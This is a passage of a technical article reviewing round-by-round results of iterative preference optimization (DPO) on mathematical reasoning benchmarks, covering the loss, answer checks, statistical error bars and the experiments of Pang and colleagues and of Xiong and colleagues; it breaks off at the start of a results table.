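# Round-by-round results of iterative preference optimization on mathematical reasoning

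## How one round works and how progress is measured

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model, in repeated rounds, on text that the model itself has written. In each round, also called an iteration, the model answers each question several times, a rule or a second model sorts the better answers from the worse, and training makes the better ones more probable. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, observe that earlier versions, aimed at general instruction-following, brought only moderate gains on reasoning tasks or even made models worse at them. Mathematics has a large advantage because many problems have a single known answer, which a short program can compare with the model's. Measuring accuracy on a fixed test after every round shows how much each further round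 adds and how soon the gains stop.

### One round on a word problem

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The answer is the total number she sold, 72.

In the procedure of Pang and colleagues, the current model first writes 30 solutions to this problem, each a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. In the first round, the current model is the seed model, here an ordinary chat model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in this step it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the solutions differ. Raising a setting called temperature increases the variation by making unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. One solution might halve 48, add the 24 to 48 and reach 72. Another might double 48 instead of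 halving it and reach 144, and a third might stop at 24, the figure for May.

Next, a script compares each solution's final answer with the answer in the dataset. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The script does not score the reasoning that leads to the answer.

The next step is to use the scores to build preference pairs, each with a correct solution (chosen) and an incorrect solution to the same problem (rejected). Pang and colleagues form ten pairs per problem, which over about 7,500 training problems leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round after filtering. A problem that the model gets right all 30 times yields no pairs because there is no incorrect solution to reject. For a problem that the model never gets right, Pang and colleagues use the human-written solution from the dataset. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning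 for LLMs*, skip both kinds of problem, which removed roughly half of the samples on their harder training set. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems that the model solves some of the time.

Each round trains the current model on these pairs. The trained model then generates 30 new solutions to each of the same problems to start the next round. The pairs stay fixed within a round, whereas reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO continually update the model on newly scored samples.

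### The DPO loss

The training step needs a formula that turns "prefer this solution to that one" into an adjustment of the model. Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences. For a problem x with a chosen solution y⁺ and a rejected solution y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

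Training averages this quantity over all pairs and changes the model so as to make it smaller. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the model in training, and π(y⁺|x) is the probability that it would write the whole chosen solution when given the problem, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.
- π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy that training leaves alone. Pang and colleagues use the model from the end of the previous round.
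- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive coefficient that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

Each logarithm of a ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one solution since the round began. At the first step π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen solution by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. With β = 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues settled on for GSM8K, the expression inside σ is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. With β = 0.5, the same change gives 5 and a loss below 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, because each pair loses its effect after a smaller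 change in the probabilities.

The formula comes from an older procedure with two stages. Developers first fit a reward model r to human comparisons, then train the language model to maximize the reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that the optimal model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) as β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the problem. This term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same problem. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, takes the probability that one response beats another to be σ of the difference in their rewards. Substituting the difference into this model gives the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model.

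Each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(rejected solution's implied reward − chosen solution's implied reward), so pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

If training runs over several rounds and each round takes the latest model as its reference, β restrains movement within a round but does not limit the total distance from the seed model. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both solutions become less probable. Pang and colleagues add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen solution.

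### Answer checks and learned judges

DPO requires a label showing which solution in a pair is better. The source of that label affects the results considerably, even though the formula is the same for any source.

An answer check, also called a verifiable reward, is a fixed rule that compares the final answer with the known one and returns right or wrong. The rule has to recognise different ways of writing the same answer. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced the MATH benchmark, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) have models put the final answer in a marked box. Their rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignore spaces and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. Lanchantin and colleagues use an open-source program, Math-Verify, for the same job. They also remove two types of problem from their training data: proofs, which are hard to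 verify by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without useful reasoning.

A learned judge is a trained model, usually a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked and then gives any new response a numerical score. Chat requests have no answer key, so Lanchantin and colleagues score a batch of responses with a reward model and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Another kind of learned judge is a language model instructed to grade responses.

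A learned judge and an answer check make different mistakes. A learned judge can give a wrong solution a high score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score solutions and used it to pick the best of many candidates. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, which they attribute to a wider search turning up more wrong solutions that happen to score well. An answer check doesn't accept a wrong final number, but it ignores the steps before it. It would pass a solution that wrongly gives Natalia's sales for May alone as 72 and stops there, because the final number matches.

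These false positives measurably harm reward models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions, labeled in different ways. Labels from a strong model trained to grade individual steps produced a noticeably better reward model than labels from final-answer checking, a difference they attributed to correct answers with faulty reasoning. The experiment trained reward models rather than models that solve problems, so it does not measure how much the same flaw harms preference optimization.

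### GSM8K, MATH and MATH-500

GSM8K contains about 8,500 problems written by people, including about 7,500 for training. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) lists 1,319 problems in the test set. Each solution takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues say a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. They estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that invalidate them.

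MATH is much harder. Its 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, come from American high-school competitions. They cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to university students, one who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

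MATH-500 consists of 500 problems chosen uniformly at random from the 5,000 in the MATH test set. Lightman and colleagues kept these for evaluation and moved the other 4,500 into their training data because they wanted more training problems. Many later papers test on only these 500 because it takes less compute than using all 5,000, though the results are less precise.

Leading models of 2026 have long since saturated both GSM8K and MATH. They score above 94% on GSM8K, according to the benchmark site CodeSOTA, and at or near the human baseline on the AIME, the invitational contest behind MATH's hardest problems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The scores below therefore measure the effect of training methods, not the state of the art.

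### Greedy accuracy, majority vote and pass@k

A model can take a test in several ways, and the same model gets quite different scores.

Greedy accuracy is the share of test problems solved when the model writes one solution, always choosing the most probable next token. Majority vote samples many solutions from the model and takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoning that correct solutions tend to agree on the answer more than incorrect ones do, even when they reach it by different routes. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k randomly sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this amounts to letting an oracle that knows the right answer choose among the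 k solutions.

Suppose Natalia's problem is in the test. The model's greedy solution ends in 144. Ten random solutions end in 72 four times, 144 three times, 24 twice and 60 once. The problem then counts as failed for greedy accuracy and as solved by majority vote. For pass@k, Chen and colleagues give an unbiased estimate from n samples of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10 and c = 4, pass@1 is 0.40, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45 = 0.67, and pass@5 is already 0.98. Had only two of the ten been correct and five ended in 144, the vote would have failed and pass@10 would still have counted the problem as solved.

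In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples, with no training in between. A greedy score from before a training round therefore can't be compared with a voted score from after it.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K solutions for 100 passes through the data. Its accuracy with a single guess improved almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses covered fewer different approaches. Similarly, greedy accuracy may rise over several rounds because the model has learned to solve new problems, or only because it has become more consistent on problems it could already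 solve occasionally. Pass@k helps to distinguish between these two explanations.

### How large a gain has to be

Any test set is a limited sample of the problems it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent problems as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For GSM8K at 80% this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

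| Test | Problems | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.1 | ±2.2 |
| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | 75% | 0.6 | ±1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 75% | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 27% | 8.1 | ±15.9 |

On AIME 2024, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model that goes from 27% to 33% has solved two more problems. Greedy decoding removes the randomness in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which problems happened to be on the test.

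If the scores from two rounds are treated as independent, the difference between them on GSM8K at around 80% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gain has to reach about 3 points to clear the 95% threshold. This is too strict for successive rounds, because both models answer the same problems and mostly get the same ones wrong. Miller recommends using the difference on each problem instead, which requires problem-by-problem results. Suppose a round turns 60 wrong answers on GSM8K into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 20 problems, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, which just clears the 95% threshold. A reader who has only the two percentages can treat a gain of half a point on GSM8K as noise and a gain of five points as real, but cannot tell whether a gain of two points is real.

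Averaging over several samples per problem also reduces the noise, up to a point. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging over unlimited samples cuts the variance by two thirds and the standard error by about 42%. The remaining variance comes from the choice of problems, and only a larger test reduces it. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 50 solutions per problem and report standard errors, computed over random seeds, of 1.1 to 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 4.3 to 7.0 on AMC23, a set of contest problems from 2023. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) advise against treating improvements within such noise as meaningful progress. Improvements in the last round or two of a training run are often that small.

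## Llama 2 70B over four rounds on GSM8K, and three on MATH and ARC-Challenge

Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University presented their experiment at NeurIPS in 2024. Far better models have since replaced the one they trained, so the scores are now of only historical interest. Later work followed the experiment's design, which used a fixed set of problems with known answers, repeated the same training procedure for several rounds, and reported a test score after each round.

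### Three runs from one seed model

The seed model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Pang and colleagues ran the method on it separately for GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school tests, to check whether the method works outside mathematics. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, built it from questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that searched a large body of text for the answer and one that counted which words tend to occur together.

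| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Samples per problem | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Pairs per problem | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Pairs per round | 55,000–60,000 | about 75,000 | 20,000, then 11,000, then 5,000 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.8 in rounds 1–2, 1.3 in rounds 3–4 | 0.8 in rounds 1–2, 1.0 in round 3 | 0.8 in rounds 1–2, 1.3 in round 3 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | none | 4 | none |

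Pang and colleagues pair each problem's correct and incorrect solutions in order, restarting either list when it runs out. A GSM8K problem with 29 correct solutions and one incorrect one still yields ten pairs, all with the same rejected solution. As wrong solutions become rarer, the pairs become less varied than their number suggests. ARC, unlike GSM8K, has no human-written reasoning to use as the correct solution, so a question that the model never answers correctly drops out of training.

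Each round starts from the previous round's model, which is also the DPO reference. The loss includes the NLL term, without which the first round reaches only 61.8% on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues train only on pairs from the latest model. They list this as a limitation and think that reusing pairs from earlier rounds could raise accuracy further.

Training on GSM8K and MATH lasted at most 5,000 steps per round, with 16 pairs in each step. Pang and colleagues chose the stopping point on GSM8K by setting aside 1,000 training examples, finding the number of steps that worked best on them, and then training again with those examples included. They chose β and the weight of the NLL term by trying several values in the first round, and kept the chosen values in later rounds. The settings therefore suit the first round best, which may explain a little of its lead over the others. They ran each experiment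 only once because fine-tuning a model this large is expensive.

### Accuracy after each round

The scores are greedy accuracy on the test set, in percent.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The seed model's 55.6% on GSM8K looks like a fair starting point. Meta reported 56.8% for the base version of Llama 2 70B with eight worked examples in the prompt, so there is little sign that the chat model lost points merely for misformatting its answers.

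The first round brings 17.5 of the 26 points gained on GSM8K, 5.2 of the 8.3 on MATH and 7.0 of the 8.9 on ARC-Challenge. Later gains inevitably shrink somewhat, because fewer errors remain to correct. To account for this, the next table gives each gain in points and, in brackets, as a share of the error rate before the round.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 17.5 (39%) | 5.2 (6%) | 7.0 (32%) |
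| Round 2 | 4.9 (18%) | 2.2 (3%) | 1.4 (9%) |
| Round 3 | 3.1 (14%) | 0.9 (1%) | 0.5 (4%) |
| Round 4 | 0.5 (3%) | – | – |

The shares fall too, so lack of room doesn't account for the slowdown. MATH makes this especially clear. After three rounds the model still fails almost four problems in five, and yet the gain has dropped from 5.2 points to 0.9. (Pang and colleagues also describe the whole improvement on GSM8K as 47%. That figure is relative to the starting score: 26 points is 47% of 55.6.)

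The fourth round's half-point gain on GSM8K is about seven problems out of 1,319. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models problem by problem and found a rule of thumb that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For GSM8K at 81%, that is 1.1 points, about twice the gain.

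The rule may be too cautious for two successive rounds of one training run. Miller gives the standard error of a difference as

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ · SE(A) · SE(B) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across problems. Wang's rule corresponds to ρ = 0.5, and a model probably agrees with its immediate predecessor more than that. But even with ρ = 0.9 the standard error is about 0.5 points, as large as the gain itself. The fourth round may have added nothing.

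By Wang's rule, the second and third rounds on GSM8K brought real improvements, of about four and almost three standard errors. On MATH, the second round's gain is equally secure, but the third round's gain of 0.9 points is only 1.6 standard errors, below the usual 95% threshold. ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 science questions, and neither of its later gains reaches the threshold. Even the two together, at 1.9 points, just miss it, so the experiment gives firm evidence of improvement on ARC-Challenge only for the first round.

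These calculations leave out the variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model after every round, and the size of that difference can't be estimated from one run per experiment.

### Two rounds against one round with twice the pairs

A second round gives the model both more pairs to learn from and newer ones. Pang and colleagues separated the two effects on GSM8K by repeating the first round with twice as many pairs, all from the seed model. The extra pairs came from additional solutions.

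| GSM8K training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One round | 73.1 |
| One round, twice the pairs | 74.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 |

Two ordinary rounds use about as many pairs in total as the round with doubled data, but they score 3.2 points higher, or nearly three standard errors. Doubling the data added 1.7 points, about a third of the second round's gain. Pang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from updating the model between batches of data.

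Updating the model changes both the pairs and the reference model, and the control doesn't separate their effects. The second round's rejected solutions are mistakes that the updated model still makes, whereas many of the seed model's mistakes have become rare by then. Adopting a new reference also resets every pair's margin to zero, so each pair again has its full effect on training. A run that updated the reference but kept the seed model's pairs would show how much each change contributes.

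The limit on training steps also complicates the comparison. At 16 pairs per step, 5,000 steps cover 80,000 pairs, but the doubled set held roughly 110,000 to 120,000. If the same limit applied to the doubled run, training ended before the model had seen all its data once, while the two-round run had up to 10,000 steps. In that case, some of the 3.2 points could reflect longer training.

In slides for a talk on the work, Pang and colleagues list more rounds as a next step toward on-policy DPO, where the current model always generates the pairs. The control gives some support to that plan, since newer pairs worked better in it than a larger set of old ones.

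### Imitating only the correct solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a simpler method than preference training, teaches a model to reproduce given solutions and makes no use of wrong ones. On GSM8K, SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions raised accuracy from 55.6% to 63.5%. SFT on the chosen solutions from the first round's pairs, nearly all generated by the model, raised it slightly more, to 65.2%, or 66.9% with twice as much data. The first preference round, which used the same chosen solutions along with the rejected ones, reached 73.1%.

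SFT on a model's own correct solutions amounts to one round of STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write solutions, kept those that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated the cycle. They started each round of training from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting, whereas Pang and colleagues continue from the latest model. When the model got a problem wrong, Zelikman and colleagues also gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds without hints, then to 10.7% after ten more rounds with hints.

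Pang and colleagues offer a hypothesis in the paper for why imitation lags behind. They found that during SFT the rejected solutions became more probable along with the chosen ones, even though SFT never used them. This is plausible, because right and wrong solutions to the same problem have much in common. A solution that doubles Natalia's April sales instead of halving them can match a correct one almost word for word. Training that makes one more probable will tend to do the same for the other, unless the loss also penalizes the wrong one. In their talk, Pang and colleagues call negative examples crucial.

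The advantage of using wrong solutions differs greatly between the datasets:

| | Seed model | SFT on chosen solutions | First preference round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 73.1 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 84.8 |

On ARC-Challenge, imitating correct solutions alone accounts for 2.0 of the 7.0 points gained in the first round. On MATH, the hardest of the three datasets, it accounts for 4.3 of 5.2 points, and the remaining 0.9 is less than two standard errors. The evidence that negative examples help therefore comes from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge.

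STaR was also run for only one round. Because it is an iterative method, the fair comparison for its 65.2% is the 73.1% that preference training reached after one round, rather than the 81.6% it reached after four. The experiment doesn't show where STaR would have levelled off for this model with more rounds.

### Majority vote before and after training

Pang and colleagues also measured accuracy by majority vote over 32 samples at temperature 0.8.

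| | Greedy, seed model | Greedy, last round | Vote, seed model | Vote, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 81.6 | 70.7 | 88.7 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 29.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 87.9 |

Before training, majority voting scored 70.7% on GSM8K, 15.1 points above greedy decoding. The seed model's greedy answer was often wrong even when its most common sampled answer was right. Greedy accuracy passed 70.7% in the first round of training, and the voted score rose by 18 points over the four rounds. Preference training therefore changed which answer was most common on many problems. If it had only made the greedy answer agree with the seed model's majority answer, greedy accuracy would have stopped near 70.7% and the voted score would not have changed.

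The gains don't show that the model learned to solve problems that had been completely beyond it, because it may only be reaching correct answers more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. A correct answer that used to appear in five of 32 samples, behind a more common wrong one, may now appear in 20. Pang and colleagues don't report pass@k scores, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

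Majority-vote accuracy rose from 88.2% after round 3 to 88.7% after round 4, another half-point gain. This adds little to the case for a fourth round because it comes from the same training run and the same 1,319 problems.

### A fixed set of problems and a shrinking supply of pairs

Pang and colleagues read the declining gains as a sign of an upper limit on learning across rounds, especially since every round reuses the same problems. On ARC, the same questions yielded about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because for more and more questions none of the 30 samples was wrong.

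At 20 pairs per question, these totals correspond to about 1,000, 550 and 250 questions. Clark and colleagues list 3,370 training questions in ARC, so the share that still supplied pairs fell from about 30% to 16% and then to 7%. Pang and colleagues report a training set of 7,700 questions, but that is close to the size of all of ARC, including the test questions.

Pang and colleagues expected wrong solutions to become scarce, so they raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to obtain more of them. On ARC, the number of pairs still fell by more than half in the third round. The higher temperature also makes the round-by-round scores harder to interpret, because rounds 2 and 3 differ in both the sampling and the model that generated the solutions. A mistake that appears only at temperature 1.3 may be one the model would rarely make under greedy decoding, in which case training against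 it would do little to improve the test score.

Sampling at a higher temperature can also lower the quality of the correct solutions. Zelikman and colleagues tried it in STaR to collect more training data, but more solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the model learned that reasoning. They used temperatures of only 0.5 and 0.7, though on a far weaker model. Preference training can use the additional wrong solutions, but its chosen solutions come from the same high-temperature samples and carry the same risk.

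Gains shrank on both GSM8K and MATH even though the number of pairs held steady, so a shortage of pairs can't fully explain the plateau. The pairs may have become less informative. Pang and colleagues never added new problems in a later round, so their experiment did not test their explanation.

Results from other groups give some reason to think the limit near 82% may have come from the model as much as from the problem set. MetaMath and WizardMath, which trained Llama 2 70B on additional, augmented problems, reached 82.3% and 81.6% on GSM8K, about as high as Pang and colleagues got with four preference rounds on the original 7,500 problems. The comparison is only suggestive, since those methods also differ in how they train. Pang and colleagues regard added problems and preference rounds as complementary, and a run that combined the two would have been a better test.

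### Lucky guesses on ARC-Challenge

An ARC question usually has four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model guesses at random on 30 samples, the chance that it never picks the right answer is 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600. So even when the model doesn't understand a question, it will almost always produce a "correct" solution whose reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, and training will make that reasoning more probable. This is much less likely on GSM8K and MATH, because a random number or formula is rarely right.

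Pang and colleagues point out this danger and judge the method robust to it because accuracy still rose. But higher accuracy is weak evidence of better reasoning here, since the test is also multiple-choice and a lucky guess counts as correct, just as it did in training.

Zelikman and colleagues faced the same problem with five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and they checked the reasoning directly. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for 50 questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's. So training on answers alone can improve the reasoning even when guessing is easy, at least on questions the model gets right. The researchers still left open how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings.

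### Other seed models

All of Pang and colleagues' scores come from a single seed model, and newer models soon scored higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reports 84.5% on GSM8K for a model with 8 billion parameters and 95.1% for one with 70 billion, both with eight worked examples in the prompt. The plateau at 81.6% was therefore not a limit of the test itself. The newer models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and their later training also included several rounds of SFT and DPO.

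The Llama team also found that adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems to the last stage of pretraining improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% on GSM8K validation problems and 6.4% on MATH, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Although this training differed from preference rounds, the result suggests that a jump like the first round's 17.5 points needs a seed model with much left to learn from such problems.

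*Step-KTO* (2025) reruns Pang and colleagues' method for three rounds, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the seed model. The gains were less stable than in 2024, and accuracy levelled off or fell in some later rounds. The rerun was a baseline for a competing method that also uses feedback on individual steps, so it may have been tuned less carefully. The test sets, MATH-500 and two sets of contest problems, were also small enough that a few answers could turn a rise into a fall. Even so, the rerun gives reason to doubt that accuracy will rise in every round with another model.

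*ImProver 2* (2026) uses the method to train models to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to make them shorter or better by some other measure. The researchers continue until the improvement on validation problems starts to fall, rather than for a fixed number of rounds, and then keep the best model. Judging by its test scores, the 2024 run on GSM8K had not reached that point after four rounds, although its last gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

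## Gemma models that call a Python interpreter, over three rounds with new problems each time

Pang and colleagues suspected that reusing the same problems limited their later rounds, but they never tried new ones. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) used a different set of problems in each of three rounds. They let the model run Python code while it worked. They also repeated the training with other reference models, values of β and sampling methods to see how each choice affects the later rounds. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

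### Solving a problem with code

Language models often make mistakes in arithmetic and algebra even when their plan for a problem is sound, and using a program for the calculations avoids many of these mistakes. The model writes a step of reasoning and some Python code, and an interpreter runs the code and returns the output as a user message. The model then writes more code or gives its final answer.

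In an example that Xiong and colleagues publish with their code, the model must work out how much more nine adults paid in total for $11 theatre tickets than seven children paid for $7 tickets. The model writes a few lines of Python that multiply and subtract, the interpreter returns 50, and the model gives that as its answer. Harder problems take several exchanges, up to a limit of six turns. When the code fails, the interpreter returns an error message.

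The interpreter makes a large difference on MATH. Xiong and colleagues list a score of 46.3% for Llama 2 70B after SFT on solutions that use code, while Pang and colleagues' version of that model reached 20.8% after three preference rounds without code. The scores depend so heavily on the tool that only the pattern of gains is comparable between the two studies.

### Leaving the interpreter's output out of the loss

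A solution now mixes the model's text with the interpreter's. Let a_h be what the model writes in turn h, o_h the interpreter's reply, and s_h everything that comes before turn h, starting with the problem. The loss, which Xiong and colleagues call multi-turn DPO, is

L = −log σ( β · Σ log[π(a_h⁺|s_h⁺) / π₀(a_h⁺|s_h⁺)] − β · Σ log[π(a_h⁻|s_h⁻) / π₀(a_h⁻|s_h⁻)] )

where the first sum runs over the turns of the chosen solution and the second over those of the rejected one. This is ordinary DPO with the interpreter's tokens masked: they stay in the context, but they add nothing to the sums.

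The true probability of an exchange is the product of the model's probabilities for its own turns and the interpreter's probabilities for its replies. The interpreter gives the same reply to the same code whichever model wrote it, so its factors cancel in the ratio of π to π₀. Without masking, the loss would include the language model's predictions of what the interpreter will print, which don't cancel because training changes them. The model could then lower the loss by predicting the interpreter's output better in chosen solutions and worse in rejected ones, neither of which helps it solve problems. Faulty code also sometimes produces a long, garbled message, which would then make up much of the text in the loss.

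Masking gives the right loss only because code is predictable. Xiong and colleagues repeat the derivation of DPO turn by turn and find that the reward of a solution is

r = β · Σ log[π(a_h|s_h) / π₀(a_h|s_h)] + V(x) + Σ ( V(s_h₊₁) − E[V(s_h₊₁)] )

Here π is the optimal model, and V(s) is its expected result from situation s, counting the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference. E averages over the replies that the same code might receive. V(x) depends only on the problem and cancels within a pair, as in ordinary DPO. The last sum measures how much better or worse the replies turned out than average. A given piece of code has only one output, so this sum is zero. If a person or another model were replying, it would not be zero, and the masked loss would credit the model for lucky replies. Xiong and colleagues say that such cases need a separately trained estimate of V.

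Masking raised the final scores of all four seed models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on GSM8K and by 1.2 to 2.4 on MATH. Several of these gains are within two standard errors, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all four models.

### 60,000 problems in three sets

Before the first round, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 510,000 correct solutions with code, which Mixtral-8x7B had generated for the GSM8K and MATH training problems. The seed models had therefore already been trained on the format and on the kind of problem in the tests. Llama-2-70B-Chat had no such training in the earlier experiment.

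The 60,000 problems for the preference rounds came from two public collections, MetaMathQA and MMIQC, and were split at random into three sets with no problem in common. The collections expand the roughly 15,000 training problems of GSM8K and MATH. Some of the new problems are rewordings, some give the final answer and ask for one of the original quantities, and some are problems that a language model composed from existing ones.

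Each round uses one set of problems. Xiong and colleagues sample 30 solutions per problem at temperature 1.0, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. In round 1, the 10 come from a version of the seed model with less fine-tuning. After the answer check, they randomly draw one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. That gives 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round, about a third as many as Pang and colleagues had on GSM8K, but each pair comes from a different problem.

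Training lasted at most one pass through the pairs. Xiong and colleagues tested the model every 50 steps on 1,000 held-out problems and kept the best version, which usually appeared between steps 150 and 600. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps, so they used 4 × 10⁻⁷ for Gemma-1.1. They left out the NLL term, which lowered the final scores when they added it to the full three-round run.

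### Accuracy after each round

Gemma-1.1-7B is an open model from Google with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy with greedy decoding in percent and each round's gain in points. The figure in brackets is the share of the remaining errors that the gain removed.

| | GSM8K | Gain | MATH | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model (after SFT) | 77.5 | – | 46.1 | – |
| Round 1 | 81.5 | 4.0 (18%) | 49.1 | 3.0 (6%) |
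| Round 2 | 82.5 | 1.0 (5%) | 49.7 | 0.6 (1%) |
| Round 3 | 83.9 | 1.4 (8%) | 51.2 | 1.5 (3%) |

The first round again brought most of the improvement, 4.0 of 6.4 points on GSM8K and 3.0 of 5.1 on MATH. The third round added more than the second on both tests, whereas in all three of Pang and colleagues' runs, every gain was smaller than the one before.

The new problems in each round are a natural explanation. When the problems never change, the remaining mistakes are ones that training has failed to fix. On new problems, the model still makes mistakes that no earlier preference pair has addressed.

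The experiment doesn't establish this, mainly because Xiong and colleagues did not run a version that reused the first 20,000 problems in every round. The rise is also small enough to be noise. On MATH, the third gain exceeds the second by 0.9 points. This difference combines three scores (round 3, minus twice round 2, plus round 1), so its standard error is √(6(1 − ρ)) times that of one score, which is 0.7 points here, where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two of these models. The standard error is 1.2 points if ρ is 0.5 and 0.55 if ρ is 0.9, so the difference isn't significant at the 95% level in either case. On GSM8K, the two gains differ by only 0.4 points, and the standard error is larger.

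The problems were also not entirely new. A problem in the third set can be a rewording of one in the first, and both may derive from a training problem that the model had already seen during SFT. Xiong and colleagues say this overlap is why each round's best version appears so early. More problems of the same sort might have added little. In slides for a talk on the work, Xiong says that DPO cannot be scaled up, since the best model emerged at about 30,000 to 50,000 samples.

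### Four seed models, and three rounds of imitation

Xiong and colleagues also ran the procedure on three other models, including the larger and newer Gemma-2-9B. They also ran three rounds of RAFT, which fine-tunes the model only on its own correct solutions. Each cell shows the GSM8K score, then the MATH score.

| | After SFT | Imitation | DPO without masking | DPO with masking |
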